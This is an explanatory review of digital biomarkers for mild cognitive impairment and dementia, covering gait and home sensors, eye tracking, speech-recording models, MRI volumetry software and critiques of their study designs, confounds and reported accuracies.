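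Researchers don't agree on which features matter most. In Ghoraani and colleagues' study, 11 of the 25 features the model used to separate MCI from healthy ageing measured variability. In a larger study, summarised in *Functional parameters indicative of mild cognitive impairment* (2020), Buchman and colleagues fitted 1,249 people, aged about 80, with a sensor on the lower back and followed them for 3.6 years. Those who took fewer steps per minute and had a less regular walking pattern were more likely to develop MCI, but neither speed nor step variability predicted it. Predicting who will develop MCI is harder than separating people who already differ, and some features that work for one task may not work for the other.

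Several newer studies use cheaper equipment, but their results are not conclusive. In 2025, HealthDay's *AI + Portable Machine IDs Older Adults With Mild Cognitive Impairment* described a test of a depth camera and force plate in 28 healthy people and 19 with MCI. The best model's reported accuracy was 83%, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 100%. These figures are inconsistent, because a model that correctly identified every healthy person and 83% of those with MCI would have an overall accuracy above 83%.

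*Accelerometer-Based Gait Analysis as a Predictive Tool for Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2025) compared 52 fairly healthy older trainees at a driving school with 23 hospital patients. People fit to take driving lessons differ from hospital patients in many ways besides memory, and some of the patients had Lewy body dementia, which often causes stiffness and shuffling directly. *Association Between Smartphone-Based IMU Turning Performance and Screening-Defined Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Hoshi, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) used a phone's sensors to study how people turn, which takes more coordination than walking straight ahead. Using a phone makes the test easy to repeat elsewhere. The study identified mild cognitive impairment with a screening test rather than a full diagnosis.

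### Fingers, eyes and finding the way

Finger tapping applies the same idea while the person is seated, so a bad knee doesn't affect the result. The person typically taps thumb and forefinger together as fast as possible, first with no other task and then while doing a mental task. Sensors record the speed and rhythm of the taps. Mancioppi and colleagues (2025) tested tapping with a mental task in 44 older adults. They found the tasks quick and easy to do, but say that clinical studies still have to validate them. Arthritis in the hands or a tremor could disturb the rhythm.

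Eye tracking uses a camera, usually with infrared light, to record where a person is looking many times a second. In one common task, a dot appears on one side of a screen, and the person has to resist the reflex to look at it and look to the other side instead. The software counts the mistakes and measures the delays. Another task shows a picture the person has already seen beside a new one. People usually look longer at the new picture, so someone who looks at both equally may not remember the old one. Neither task requires speaking or writing, which could help people with little schooling or difficulty speaking, though poor eyesight would still interfere with the tests.

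Practical Neurology's *Digital Biomarkers May Support Alzheimer Disease Screening in Primary Care* (2026) reports on a conference poster that reviewed seven studies of various digital tests. In those studies, eye tracking identified people with cognitive impairment and outperformed blood tests. The comparison may not be quite fair, because blood tests measure amyloid and tau, not impairment. They can be worse than eye tracking at detecting impairment and still be much better at detecting Alzheimer's disease.

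Navigation tests have the clearest link to the biology of Alzheimer's disease. The entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus help people keep track of where they are, and they are among the first parts of the brain that the disease damages. Ullah, Akbar and colleagues (2026) note in *Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* that people at risk can have trouble navigating before they have trouble remembering.

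In one kind of virtual-reality test, the person puts on a headset and walks from one marker to a second and then a third. The markers then disappear, and the person has to return to the start from memory. The error is the distance between where they stop and the starting point. Studies reviewed in Practical Neurology linked both poor virtual navigation and slow turning during a second task to a shrunken hippocampus. The review concluded that digital tests of this kind still need standard thresholds, consistent results across devices and studies that follow people over time. Headsets also make some people dizzy, and familiarity with video games may help others.

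### Sensors in the home

All of these tests capture a few minutes of performance, usually in front of an examiner, while passive monitoring records people's everyday activity. The simplest version measures walking speed with infrared motion sensors in a hallway. If two sensors are two metres apart and the second responds 2.5 seconds after the first, the person was walking at 0.8 metres per second. Over a month, the system can collect hundreds of measurements without the person having to remember a device or an appointment.

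A clinic measures walking speed once, perhaps on a bad day or when the person is making an effort. Home sensors measure it repeatedly, so researchers can compare a person's range of speeds with their range a year earlier. A woman who walks at 1.0 metre per second may look normal for her age even if she walked at 1.3 two years ago. *Functional parameters indicative of mild cognitive impairment* describes a study that used ceiling motion sensors to follow people aged 70 and over at home for three years. Their range of walking speeds was different when they had MCI from when they were cognitively healthy. As they developed MCI, their daily activities also became harder for the system to tell apart and often happened later in the day. Basic motion sensors cannot identify who set them off, so this approach works best for people who live alone.

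Wearable devices can also record activity outside the home, as well as sleep. *RADAR-AD*, a study of several remote monitoring technologies, found that people with Alzheimer's disease were less active than healthy people, had less REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) and walked differently. Models based on these technologies identified people with mild symptoms with an AUC of 0.73, which is modest for so much data. A questionnaire also separated the groups well, and it has the advantage of covering everyday tasks directly.

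Long-term monitoring may be more useful alongside a memory test than in place of one. Thistle's *Dementia Risk Screening Should Include Dual Gait Speed Alongside Memory Assessment* reports on a study of 16,855 relatively healthy people over 65 in Australia and the United States. The researchers concluded that a decline in both walking speed and memory, the "dual" in the title, may be the best guide to a person's future risk of dementia. Applying this finding does not require sensors, since a nurse can measure walking speed once a year with a stopwatch.

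Minder, a platform from the UK Dementia Research Institute, monitors people at home who already have dementia. It uses motion and door sensors, smart plugs that show when someone uses the kettle, and a mat that records sleep. Software learns the household's usual pattern and looks for departures from it. For example, if a man starts getting up six times a night to use the bathroom, he may have a urinary infection, and a clinical team can check on him before he becomes seriously ill. Minder could show what continuous monitoring adds to care, but spotting infections in people with dementia would not show that the sensors can detect dementia itself.

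### Other reasons for slowing down

Suppose hallway sensors show that a 78-year-old woman's walking speed has fallen from 1.0 to 0.8 metres per second over the winter. She may be developing dementia, but a painful knee, a new sleeping pill, early Parkinson's disease, frailty after an illness or fear of walking after a fall could also slow her. Most of these, like dementia, become more common with age. Comparing her speed with her own earlier measurements shows that she has slowed, but not why. Ullah and colleagues therefore advise treating most digital measurements as signs of changed function or raised risk, not of a particular disease, unless researchers have validated them against biological tests.

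Dual-task cost helps with this, because a stiff knee slows both walks and its effect partly cancels out. But someone with pain or poor balance may have to think about every step, and then counting backwards will slow them more than it would slow a steady walker. Parkinson's disease makes the problem worse, since it affects movement directly, often makes walking during a second task harder, and can itself lead to dementia.

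The main studies provide little evidence of how often this would cause false alarms. Nobody in Ghoraani and colleagues' study had a mobility impairment that a clinician could detect, so its 86% accuracy does not apply to people with bad hips. Obuchi and colleagues asked about stroke, but not about medicines, depression or neuromuscular problems. In their study, 11% of the impaired group had had a stroke, compared with 5% of the others. A stroke can damage both thinking and walking, so the model may partly have been detecting the effects of stroke on the legs.

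Guimarães, Sousa and colleagues (2023), in *Minding your steps*, more usefully recruited people who already had limited mobility, but their pilot study had only 29 participants. A larger study could compare two groups with equally severe arthritis, one with cognitive impairment and one without. Until a walking test can tell those groups apart, doctors have good reason to check the joints, medicines and risk of falling, as well as the memory, of a patient whose walking has slowed.

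## Speech recordings

Speech, like walking, depends on movement, but it also draws heavily on memory, attention and planning. A knee problem that affects walking does not make it harder to find words. Speech is also easy to collect, since software can analyse a minute of talking recorded on a phone. Researchers have linked cognitive decline to slower speech, more pauses and repetitions, and the use of fewer nouns and more pronouns, according to *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025).

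### From a picture to a score

Many studies use the "Cookie Theft" picture, a drawing from a standard test for language disorders. In it, a boy on a tipping stool reaches for the cookie jar while a woman dries dishes and the sink beside her overflows. An examiner or a computer voice asks the person to describe everything going on in the picture.

The software first evens out the volume and marks which parts of the recording contain speech. A speech recogniser then writes a transcript. Researchers judge recognisers by their word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said, and it can exceed 100%. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, ran OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, on recordings of 158 German patients. The larger version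 had an error rate of 19% when patients read numbers aloud but 123% when they counted symbols. The second rate was so high largely because Whisper added words that nobody had said during long pauses, which are one of the signs used to detect dementia.

Here is an invented description, with the length of each pause in seconds:

> The boy is up on the (1.5) the thing, and he is getting (0.8) those. And she is, um, she is drying it, and (2.2) it is running over.

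A second speaker describes the same events:

> The boy is standing on a stool and taking cookies from the jar. The mother is drying a plate while the sink overflows.

Suppose the first speaker took 15 seconds and the second took 10, including one second of silence. The software can then measure features of their timing, words and grammar.

| Feature | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
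| Words, leaving out "um" | 25 | 23 |
| Words per minute | 100 | 138 |
| Share of time silent | 30% | 10% |
| Pronouns | 6 (he, those, she, she, it, it) | 0 |
| Nouns | 2 | 7 |
| Vague nouns | 1 ("thing") | 0 |

Both speakers noticed the same things, but the first does not say what the boy is getting or what is running over.

Other features come from the sound itself, such as pitch, loudness and jitter (slight unevenness in the vibration of the voice). The widely used program openSMILE takes either 88 or 6,373 measurements from each recording, as Jouaiti and Ma (2026) describe in *All I Hear is Noise*. With thousands of measurements and only a few hundred speakers, a model can easily find some that separate the groups by chance.

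A neural network can also turn the transcript or the sound directly into a list of numbers, called an embedding. One common text network produces 768 numbers. No single number corresponds to a simple feature such as pronouns or pauses, but similar descriptions get similar lists. A classifier then combines either kind of numbers into a score, often by logistic regression, as in the digital clock test.

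### What general-purpose models changed

Until about 2019, most researchers chose features by hand and often had people type the transcripts. This worked fairly well. Fraser and colleagues reached 81–82% accuracy with vocabulary and grammar features, according to *Predicting Cognitive Decline* (2025). A few hundred short recordings are enough to fit a simple model like theirs, but far too few to train a neural network to model a language.

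Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa removed that obstacle. Their developers had already trained them to predict hidden words in huge amounts of ordinary text, so dementia researchers only needed to adjust them on their own transcripts, a step called fine-tuning. A model that has learned which words usually follow "the boy is standing on a" has some basis for treating "thing" as unusual, even without a list of vague words. The speech model wav2vec 2.0 learns in a similar way from audio recordings that have no transcripts.

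Researchers often report the results as an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value (PPV):

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

A test with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 score of 0.80. *Multilingual Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Speech* (Abdelhalim, Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) lists F1 scores on one well-known dataset ranging from 0.74 for an older type of classifier to 0.90 for RoBERTa, a language model. These scores come from different studies that divided the data differently, so the language model may not account for all of the difference.

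*PROCESS-2* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing several methods on recordings of the same 400 people, half of them with MCI or dementia. For the Cookie Theft description, the best language model had an F1 of 0.85. The best simpler model reached 0.76 using the same transcripts and 0.70 using openSMILE's sound measurements. When the task was to separate dementia, MCI and healthy ageing, the best language model's F1 was only slightly higher than the best simpler model's, at 0.59 against 0.56.

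The 0.85 also depended on transcripts typed by people. With automatic transcripts, the best F1 for the Cookie Theft description was 0.72, and combining it with two other speaking tasks raised this to 0.80. The recognisers had word error rates of about 40% and 60%, partly because the typed transcripts they were compared with included hesitations and speaker labels. A clinic would have to use automatic transcripts to save much staff time, so 0.80 is the more relevant figure.

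Some researchers have asked a general model that accepts audio whether a speaker is impaired, without first training it on recordings of patients. In *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (2025), Qwen2-Audio averaged 56% across the groups on the Cookie Theft task, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on fluency tasks, such as naming as many animals as possible in a minute. Qwen2-Audio is an early model of this kind, and newer ones may well do better.

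### The Pitt recordings and the challenges

Much of this research relies on one set of recordings. The University of Pittsburgh recorded 104 healthy older people and 208 with probable or possible Alzheimer's disease, many of them more than once. The online archive DementiaBank shares these Pitt recordings with approved researchers. By 2024, 543 papers had cited the recordings, according to *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024).

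The recordings gave researchers a shared test, but not a very fair one. People aged 75 or over made 38% of the recordings in the Alzheimer's group but only 8% of those in the healthy group (Sun, Chandra and colleagues, 2026, *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*), so a model could do quite well by recognising older voices. Teams also chose different subsets for training and testing, which made their results hard to compare.

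The ADReSS challenge of 2020 addressed both problems. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) selected 156 Pitt recordings, half from people with Alzheimer's disease, balanced the groups by age and gender, reduced the background noise and gave every team the same data. Liu and colleagues list accuracies of 73% and 79% for systems that used only the sound. *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (2021) describes a second challenge, ADReSSo, which expanded the set to 237 recordings, withheld the typed transcripts and also asked teams to predict who would decline. Sound-only systems identified Alzheimer's disease with 77–79% accuracy.

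Later challenges covered milder impairment. In TAUKADIAL, teams had to detect MCI from recordings of older people describing pictures in Chinese or English (*Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English*, 2024). Several systems did well when their developers trained and tested them on different parts of the training set, but scored below 60% on the official test set, according to *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025). In the 2025 PROCESS challenge, teams had to classify people as healthy, having MCI or having dementia (*Leveraging Cascaded Binary Classification and Multimodal Fusion for Dementia Detection*, 2025).

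Its successor, PROCESS-2, includes 200 healthy people, 150 with MCI and 50 with dementia. The three groups have similar average ages. Participants recorded themselves on their own laptops and tablets, mostly at home. The best F1 for separating impaired from healthy people is 0.85, only slightly higher than the accuracy Fraser and colleagues reached about ten years earlier. But the task is harder in PROCESS-2, because most of the impaired people have MCI and the recordings contain household noise.

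The test set has only 80 people. If a model classifies 68 of them correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be from about 76% to 91%. The 0.85 result is also the best of dozens of combinations of model, task and transcript, so it is probably partly due to luck.

The best three-way model, which used the animal-naming task, correctly identified 6 of the 10 people with dementia, 16 of the 30 with MCI and 30 of the 40 healthy people. If either diagnosis counts as a positive result, it flagged 32 of the 40 impaired people and 10 of the 40 healthy ones. The model might be useful for sorting referrals, but it is not accurate enough to determine which condition someone has.

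### Silence, background noise and cleaning

Liu and colleagues found a more basic problem with the Pitt recordings. On these recordings, their wav2vec model distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 97% accuracy, compared with about 80% on ADReSS and on a separate Mandarin dataset. They suspected that something other than speech was helping the model.

They first trained a model on the participants' own speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It identified the participant's diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 64% in the Mandarin dataset. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is struggling, so this result alone was not conclusive. The team then cut out all the speech, joined the silent parts together and trained a new model on them. Accuracy was 98.9%, but only 57% on silence from the Mandarin recordings.

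Liu and colleagues attribute this to background noise and other recording conditions that differed between the two groups. They call it a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language. When they reduced the noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63%, and accuracy on the full recordings fell from 97% to 82%. High scores from models that used the original Pitt audio are therefore doubtful. Models that read only typed transcripts are much less exposed to this problem because they don't process the noise.

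Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five datasets covering depression, Parkinson's disease, stuttering and dysarthria (difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech). Models often did about as well with silence as with speech. In the dysarthria dataset, which has only 15 speakers, a wav2vec-based model had an F1 of 0.90 with silence and 0.87 with full recordings. In the stuttering dataset, recording locations could be identified from silence with an F1 of 0.89. The problem was less severe in one of the two Parkinson's datasets, where silence gave much worse results than speech (0.46 against 0.74).

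Sun and colleagues tested whether removing the noise, as the organisers of ADReSS had done, produces a model that works on other recordings. They trained the same kinds of model on the original Pitt recordings, on DementiaBank's cleaned copy and on three challenge datasets drawn from them, two cleaned and one not. They then tested all the models on 56 separate Cookie Theft recordings, made by different people under different conditions.

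The cleaned challenge datasets gave better results when the test recordings came from the same dataset. On the separate recordings, the model trained on the original, noisy Pitt data did best, with an F1 of 0.745. Sun and colleagues also applied five noise-removal programs to the training recordings. Cleaning the test recordings with the same program helped, but the results were still worse than when both sets were left unprocessed.

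These findings are consistent with Liu and colleagues'. A model can use the noise in the Pitt recordings to predict the diagnosis only when it is tested on more Pitt recordings, so the score of 0.745, from recordings made elsewhere, is a more reliable guide to the original data than 97%. Noise removal can also distort the voice. With only 56 test recordings, though, small differences between the cleaning methods mean little.

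Cleaning also changed the results of Kimi-Audio, a general audio model that the team had not trained on patients. On the original Pitt recordings, its F1 was 0.67 for detecting Alzheimer's disease and 0.66 for detecting healthy people. On cleaned copies of the same recordings, the first score rose to 0.73 and the second fell to 0.45, because the model classed more people as having Alzheimer's disease.

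Video-call platforms apply their own noise reduction and compression, which can affect sound measurements, as Saunders, Haider and colleagues (2026) note in *The collection of speech data for the assessment of cognition remotely*. A clinic may not have full control over this processing, so a software update could change a patient's score even if the patient's condition has not changed.

### The same markers in four datasets

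Even with perfect recordings, a marker that works in one study may not work in another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, tested this with four datasets totalling 663 speakers: Pitt; TAUKADIAL; Chou, a Mandarin picture-description dataset; and NCMMSC, a Mandarin dataset that mixes picture description, fluency tests and conversation. They grouped people with Alzheimer's disease, MCI and other impairments together and compared them with healthy people.

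The team first calculated 70 markers, including pauses, speech rate, vocabulary and repetition. For each marker, they checked whether the impaired group scored higher or lower than the healthy group in each dataset. The direction differed between datasets for 59 of the 70 markers. Impaired people were silent for a larger share of the time than healthy people in three datasets, but a smaller share in NCMMSC. They spoke faster in NCMMSC and Pitt, and slower in the other two. Such differences can come from the task or from how researchers trimmed the recordings.

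The figure of 59 includes any change of direction, however small. If a marker had no connection with impairment, its direction in each dataset would be equally likely to go either way, and it would change somewhere among four separate datasets seven times out of eight. About 61 of 70 such markers would therefore change direction. Many of the 59 may carry little information rather than truly reverse. Either way, a doctor should not treat frequent pauses as a reliable sign of dementia.

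Eleven markers differed in the same direction between the groups in all four datasets. These included the shares of pronouns and of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "she"), which were higher in the impaired group, and the ratio of content words to function words, which was lower. Timestamp coverage, roughly the share of the recording that the timed transcript accounts for, was also lower. The first three measure much the same thing, since pronouns are function words. About nine markers would have kept the same direction by chance, so consistency alone is weak evidence. The evidence for pronouns is stronger because earlier studies had already linked them to cognitive decline.

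The team then trained models on three datasets and tested them on the fourth, rotating until each had served as the test set. A model based on XLM-R, a multilingual language model, had an average AUC of 0.769. Its AUC was 0.968 on Chou, 0.739 on Pitt and 0.520 on NCMMSC, the last barely better than guessing. Models based on wav2vec showed a similar pattern but did worse on average.

The 0.968 may be too high. Lu and colleagues describe their TAUKADIAL data as Mandarin, but its 169 speakers and 507 recordings match the totals for the whole challenge, which included both English and Chinese. The challenge's training set had 67 Chinese speakers. If half of the 40 people in its test set spoke Chinese, the challenge had 87 Chinese speakers with three recordings each, exactly the size of the Chou dataset. These could be the same people, in which case the model was tested on people it had already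 learned from, a form of data leakage. The results on Pitt and NCMMSC, the two lowest, do not have this problem.

As a remedy, the team averaged the language model's score with a second score built from four markers. In each round, they chose the four markers that worked best in the three training datasets from a shortlist of 24. The share of pronouns was the only marker chosen every time. Giving the two scores equal weight raised the average AUC from 0.769 to 0.785. Giving the markers three quarters of the weight raised the AUC on NCMMSC from 0.520 to 0.615.

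These gains are modest. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement on NCMMSC runs from −0.004 to 0.195, so the true gain could be zero. An AUC of 0.615 would also be too low for a clinic to use. But the study makes a good case for reporting a model's worst result alongside its average, because a patient attends only one clinic, where the model may perform worse than its average across four.

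In *Speech-derived digital biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, Wang and Zhong found that studies typically reported AUCs of 0.88–0.95 for separating Alzheimer's disease from healthy ageing, and 0.87–0.99 for mild cognitive impairment (MCI). MCI is harder to detect than Alzheimer's disease, so its higher top figure probably reflects small or easy studies. Most of the studies they reviewed had no external validation.

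### Systems tried with patients

Some teams have studied patients at memory clinics instead of using archived recordings. Braun and colleagues studied 158 patients who took the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a German dementia screening test, as part of their normal care. Some had strong dialects, and all wore surgical masks. The software scored the spoken parts of the test and estimated the total score without the two tasks that patients do by hand. Its estimates had a correlation of up to 0.95 with the experts' scores, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that software could do much of the scoring. It does not show that software detects dementia better than the existing test, because its estimates were compared with experts' scores on that same test.

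CognoSpeak, from the University of Sheffield, replaces the examiner too. The person opens a web page, chooses one of four animated characters and answers the character's questions aloud. Some questions are conversational, such as what the person did at the weekend. The person also does standard tasks, such as naming animals and describing the Cookie Theft picture. Its developers want it to help decide who needs to see a specialist and whose memory problems have a cause other than dementia, such as depression or anxiety.

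Pahar, Tao and colleagues (2025) report results in *CognoSpeak* for 126 people, of whom 12 had dementia, 51 had MCI and 63 were healthy. A language model reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.72 for the best model based on sound. Fewer than 6% of users needed help to finish. However, the healthy group was about ten years younger on average, and the answers to one question, about people's school and the age they left, could easily reveal their generation. The same team used the same system to collect the PROCESS-2 dataset, in which the groups are of similar age. The best F1 on that dataset was 0.85, which suggests that age was not the main reason for the earlier result.

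Neither study tests CognoSpeak's intended use, because both mainly compare patients with healthy volunteers. Speech is also a weak guide to the cause of an impairment. Saunders and colleagues describe a study in which people with amyloid in the brain paused more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of measurements they tested.

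### Correcting the diagnoses used for training

The Sheffield team has since renamed its system CognoMemory and opened it to the public. This brought in many more recordings, but the diagnoses are less reliable because volunteers report their own. Someone diagnosed with MCI four years ago may have dementia by now, and someone who reports being healthy may have declined without noticing. A model trained on these diagnoses will learn some of the errors.

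Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, tried to correct them. They had 720 people to train on, of whom only 36 came from clinics. All 720 had also taken online tests of attention, planning and memory. The most successful method replaced the labels using the memory score, by calculating how far each person was from the healthy average:

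z = (person's score − healthy average) / healthy standard deviation

A z-score of −2.5 or below counted as dementia, one above −2.5 and up to −1.5 as MCI, and anything higher as healthy. The healthy average was about 110 and the dementia cut-off about 77, which puts the MCI cut-off at about 90. Someone who scored 85 would count as having MCI, whatever they had reported. The team also used Montreal Cognitive Assessment scores where available.

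The team then trained language models on the old and new labels and tested both on 150 other people, all with a diagnosis from a clinic. When the models used all the questions, the new labels raised the F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 for separating impaired from healthy people, and from 0.60 to 0.68 for separating all three groups. These gains were larger than those from changing the language model or the speech recogniser.

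Age could explain part of this. The method compares everyone with the same healthy average, and older people tend to score lower on memory tests, so the new labels may partly train the model to detect age. That would improve its results on these 150 people, because the healthy ones averaged 69 years old, those with MCI 74 and those with dementia 78. If ages in each group roughly follow a bell curve, age alone would separate impaired from healthy people with an AUC of about 0.84. But the new labels also raised the F1 by about 0.09 on PROCESS-2, where the groups have similar ages, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

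The F1 also rose by 0.04 on Pitt and 0.05 on ADReSS. ADReSS is a selection of Pitt recordings, and PROCESS-2 comes from the same system as the training data, although the paper treats all three as independent checks. The team compared nine ways of relabelling and highlighted the best, but some of the others made the results worse. It left out multilingual speakers because its earlier work had found current AI unreliable for them.

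The new labels are better suited to finding impairment than to separating dementia from MCI. The average memory score was 79 for people with dementia and 77 for those with MCI, so memory scores did not distinguish the two groups. That distinction depends on daily function, which neither the memory test nor the recording measures directly.

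## Brain scans, alone and combined with other data

A speech recording may show that someone's thinking has declined, but it gives little indication of the cause. Brain scans are better for identifying the cause because different diseases damage different parts of the brain. Many memory clinic patients have a scan anyway, so software can often use images the hospital already has.

Some of this software only measures the size of structures such as the hippocampus and leaves the diagnosis to a doctor. Other software classifies scans, giving a diagnosis or the probability of one. A radiologist can check a measurement against the image, but a classification is harder to check because it may draw on the whole brain.

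### From an MRI scan to a percentile

Measurement tools usually work on a T1-weighted MRI scan, a common type that shows grey matter, white matter and fluid in different shades. The scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes called voxels, each with its own brightness. The software assigns each voxel to a structure, a step called segmentation. Some programs do this by stretching a reference brain that experts have labelled to fit the patient's. Others use a neural network trained on labelled scans.

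The software then counts the voxels in each structure. If each voxel is one cubic millimetre and 6,300 of them belong to the left and right hippocampus, their combined volume is 6.3 cubic centimetres. This volume means little by itself, because people with large heads tend to have large hippocampi and the hippocampus shrinks somewhat in healthy ageing. The software therefore divides the hippocampal volume by the volume inside the skull and compares the result with those of healthy people of the same age and sex.

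Suppose the patient is a woman of 72 whose skull has room for 1,500 cubic centimetres. Her hippocampi fill 0.42% of it. In an invented reference group, healthy women of her age average 0.50%, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Her z-score, the number of standard deviations between her and the healthy average, is:

z = (0.42 − 0.50) / 0.05 = −1.6

If the healthy values follow a bell curve, about 5.5% of healthy women her age have smaller hippocampi for their head size. Quantib ND, a commercial program that Calloni, Diena and colleagues tested in *MRI approach to the patient with suspected dementia* (2026), highlights in red any region below the fifth percentile, so it would not highlight hers. But if the software had measured her hippocampi as 1% smaller, her z-score would be −1.68, or about the 4.6th percentile, and the region would turn red. A slight movement in the scanner could plausibly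 cause an error of that size.

A red region is not a diagnosis either, because by definition 5% of healthy people fall below the fifth percentile for any one region. If a report covered ten regions and their sizes varied independently, about 40% of healthy people would have at least one region in red. In practice the sizes are related, so the share would be lower, though still above 5%.

The percentile also depends on who is in the reference group. Pemberton, Zaki and colleagues (2021), in *Technical and clinical validation of commercial automated volumetric MRI tools*, found that companies' reference groups ranged from about 100 people to about 8,000, mostly covering ages 20 to 90. If 100 people are spread evenly over those ages, only about 14 are in their seventies, so the software has to estimate the fifth percentile for a 72-year-old mostly from people of other ages.

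### Whether the measurements help radiologists

Pemberton and colleagues looked for evidence, as of early 2021, on 17 measurement products that regulators in Europe or the United States had cleared for sale. For 11 of them, they found published technical studies, such as comparisons between the software's outlines and outlines drawn by hand. Only four had published studies in which doctors used the reports on people with suspected dementia, which matter more to a clinic. The team found no study of any product in everyday practice that measured, for example, whether patients benefited or radiologists worked faster. The products have since spread beyond MRI. A version of NeuroQuant for PET scans received US clearance in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Cortechs.ai's NeuroQuant PET* (2026).

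Radiologists already rate shrinkage of the hippocampus and the tissue around it by eye, without software, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). This costs nothing extra, but the scale is coarse, and two radiologists can rate the same scan differently. In a European survey that Pemberton and colleagues cite, 81% of 193 centres routinely used this scale and about 6% regularly used measurement software.

Persson, Rhodius‐Meester and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe*, tested whether NeuroQuant improves these ratings. They used scans of 366 patients from a memory clinic in Oslo. Of these, 201 had dementia, 86 had MCI and 79 had subjective cognitive decline, meaning they had noticed a problem but did well on tests. Two experienced neuroradiologists rated the scans, knowing only each patient's age and sex. For the first 190 patients, one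 of them also saw NeuroQuant's percentile for the hippocampus and the other did not. For the other 176, they swapped. Neither rated the same patient twice, so memory of an earlier rating could not affect the result.

| | Dementia or subjective decline (AUC) | Alzheimer's disease or another cause (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Radiologist with NeuroQuant | 0.79 | 0.50 |
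| NeuroQuant percentile alone | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The software did not clearly help the radiologists. Their AUC for separating dementia from subjective decline rose from 0.76 to 0.79, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). NeuroQuant's percentile alone did significantly better than either kind of rating. The radiologists seem to have discounted a number that was more accurate than their own judgement. Persson and colleagues suggest they did so because they had long experience of rating scans by eye and much less of using the software.

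The software's advantage over the radiologists may be larger than the measured gap. The patients with dementia were almost eight years older on average than those with subjective decline, and that age difference alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.74. Visible shrinkage increases with age, so some of the radiologists' 0.76 may reflect the patients' ages. NeuroQuant reached 0.85 even after adjusting for age.

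Among patients over 65, seeing the percentile significantly raised the radiologists' AUC, from 0.68 to 0.79. Among younger patients, it fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The researchers had not expected this pattern, and it needs to be confirmed in another group of patients. Earlier findings on who benefits are also mixed. Persson and colleagues cite one study in which computer-generated maps helped junior radiologists but not senior ones, and another in which volume reports mainly helped experienced radiologists.

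Persson and colleagues conclude that a radiologist's rating of this region adds nothing when a measurement is available. That is a fair reading of their results, but the results cover only one rating of one region. A radiologist also looks for tumours, strokes and bleeding, which a hippocampal percentile would not reveal.

The measurement was also poor at separating Alzheimer's disease from other causes of impairment, with an AUC of 0.60. Between 30% and 60% of people with Alzheimer's disease have no shrinkage of the hippocampus, and other diseases can shrink it too. Degree of impairment is a simpler question, but measurements still overlapped a good deal between groups. The average percentile was 62 for people with subjective decline, 40 for those with MCI and 20 for those with dementia, with a standard deviation of between 25 and 30 in each group.

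Calloni and colleagues reached a less favourable result with Quantib ND in Milan. They studied 133 people whose doctors suspected a disease such as Alzheimer's, which is a more realistic comparison than one with healthy volunteers. Of these, 98 turned out to have such a disease and 35 did not. The software correctly identified 56% of those with a disease and 74% of those without. A radiologist with two years' experience, rating the scans by eye, correctly identified 77% and 51% respectively, and one with ten years' experience identified 79% and 62%.

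The Oslo and Milan results conflict less than they seem. The Oslo team compared AUCs, which do not depend on a threshold. In Milan, the software used a strict threshold, flagging only regions below the fifth percentile, while the radiologists counted a scan as abnormal if any one of three rating scales was raised. With a looser threshold, the software would have caught more patients but wrongly flagged more of the others. A hospital that relies only on the program's red highlights could miss many people with dementia, even if the underlying measurements are good.

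### How a network learns from a whole scan

A classifier can use the whole scan, without anyone choosing the hippocampus in advance. *MEMOIR-VLM* (Gidwani, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. Software removes the skull from the image, aligns the brain with a standard template and puts the brightness on a common scale. At a resolution of two millimetres, each scan then has about 900,000 voxels.

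A convolutional network passes many small filters over this grid. Each filter multiplies the brightness of the voxels in a small block by a set of weights and adds up the results. The total is high where the block matches the filter's pattern, such as a boundary between tissue and fluid. Later layers combine these matches into larger patterns, perhaps a widened gap beside a shrunken hippocampus, and the last layer converts them into a probability for each diagnosis. The weights start out random, so the first probabilities are useless. The computer compares the probabilities for each scan with the known diagnosis, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

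A network can soon start memorising the training set when each scan has 900,000 voxels and there are only a couple of thousand people. Gidwani and colleagues planned 30 passes through their 1,889 training cases, but the model did best on new people after the fifth pass and then got worse.

### What a PET scan adds

MRI shows the brain's structure, while FDG-PET shows how much sugar each part of it uses. Staff inject a small amount of radioactive glucose, and the scanner detects where it collects. Less active areas absorb less of it and look darker. Brain cells can start to fail before enough of them die to cause visible shrinkage, so FDG-PET can sometimes reveal a disease that MRI does not yet show.

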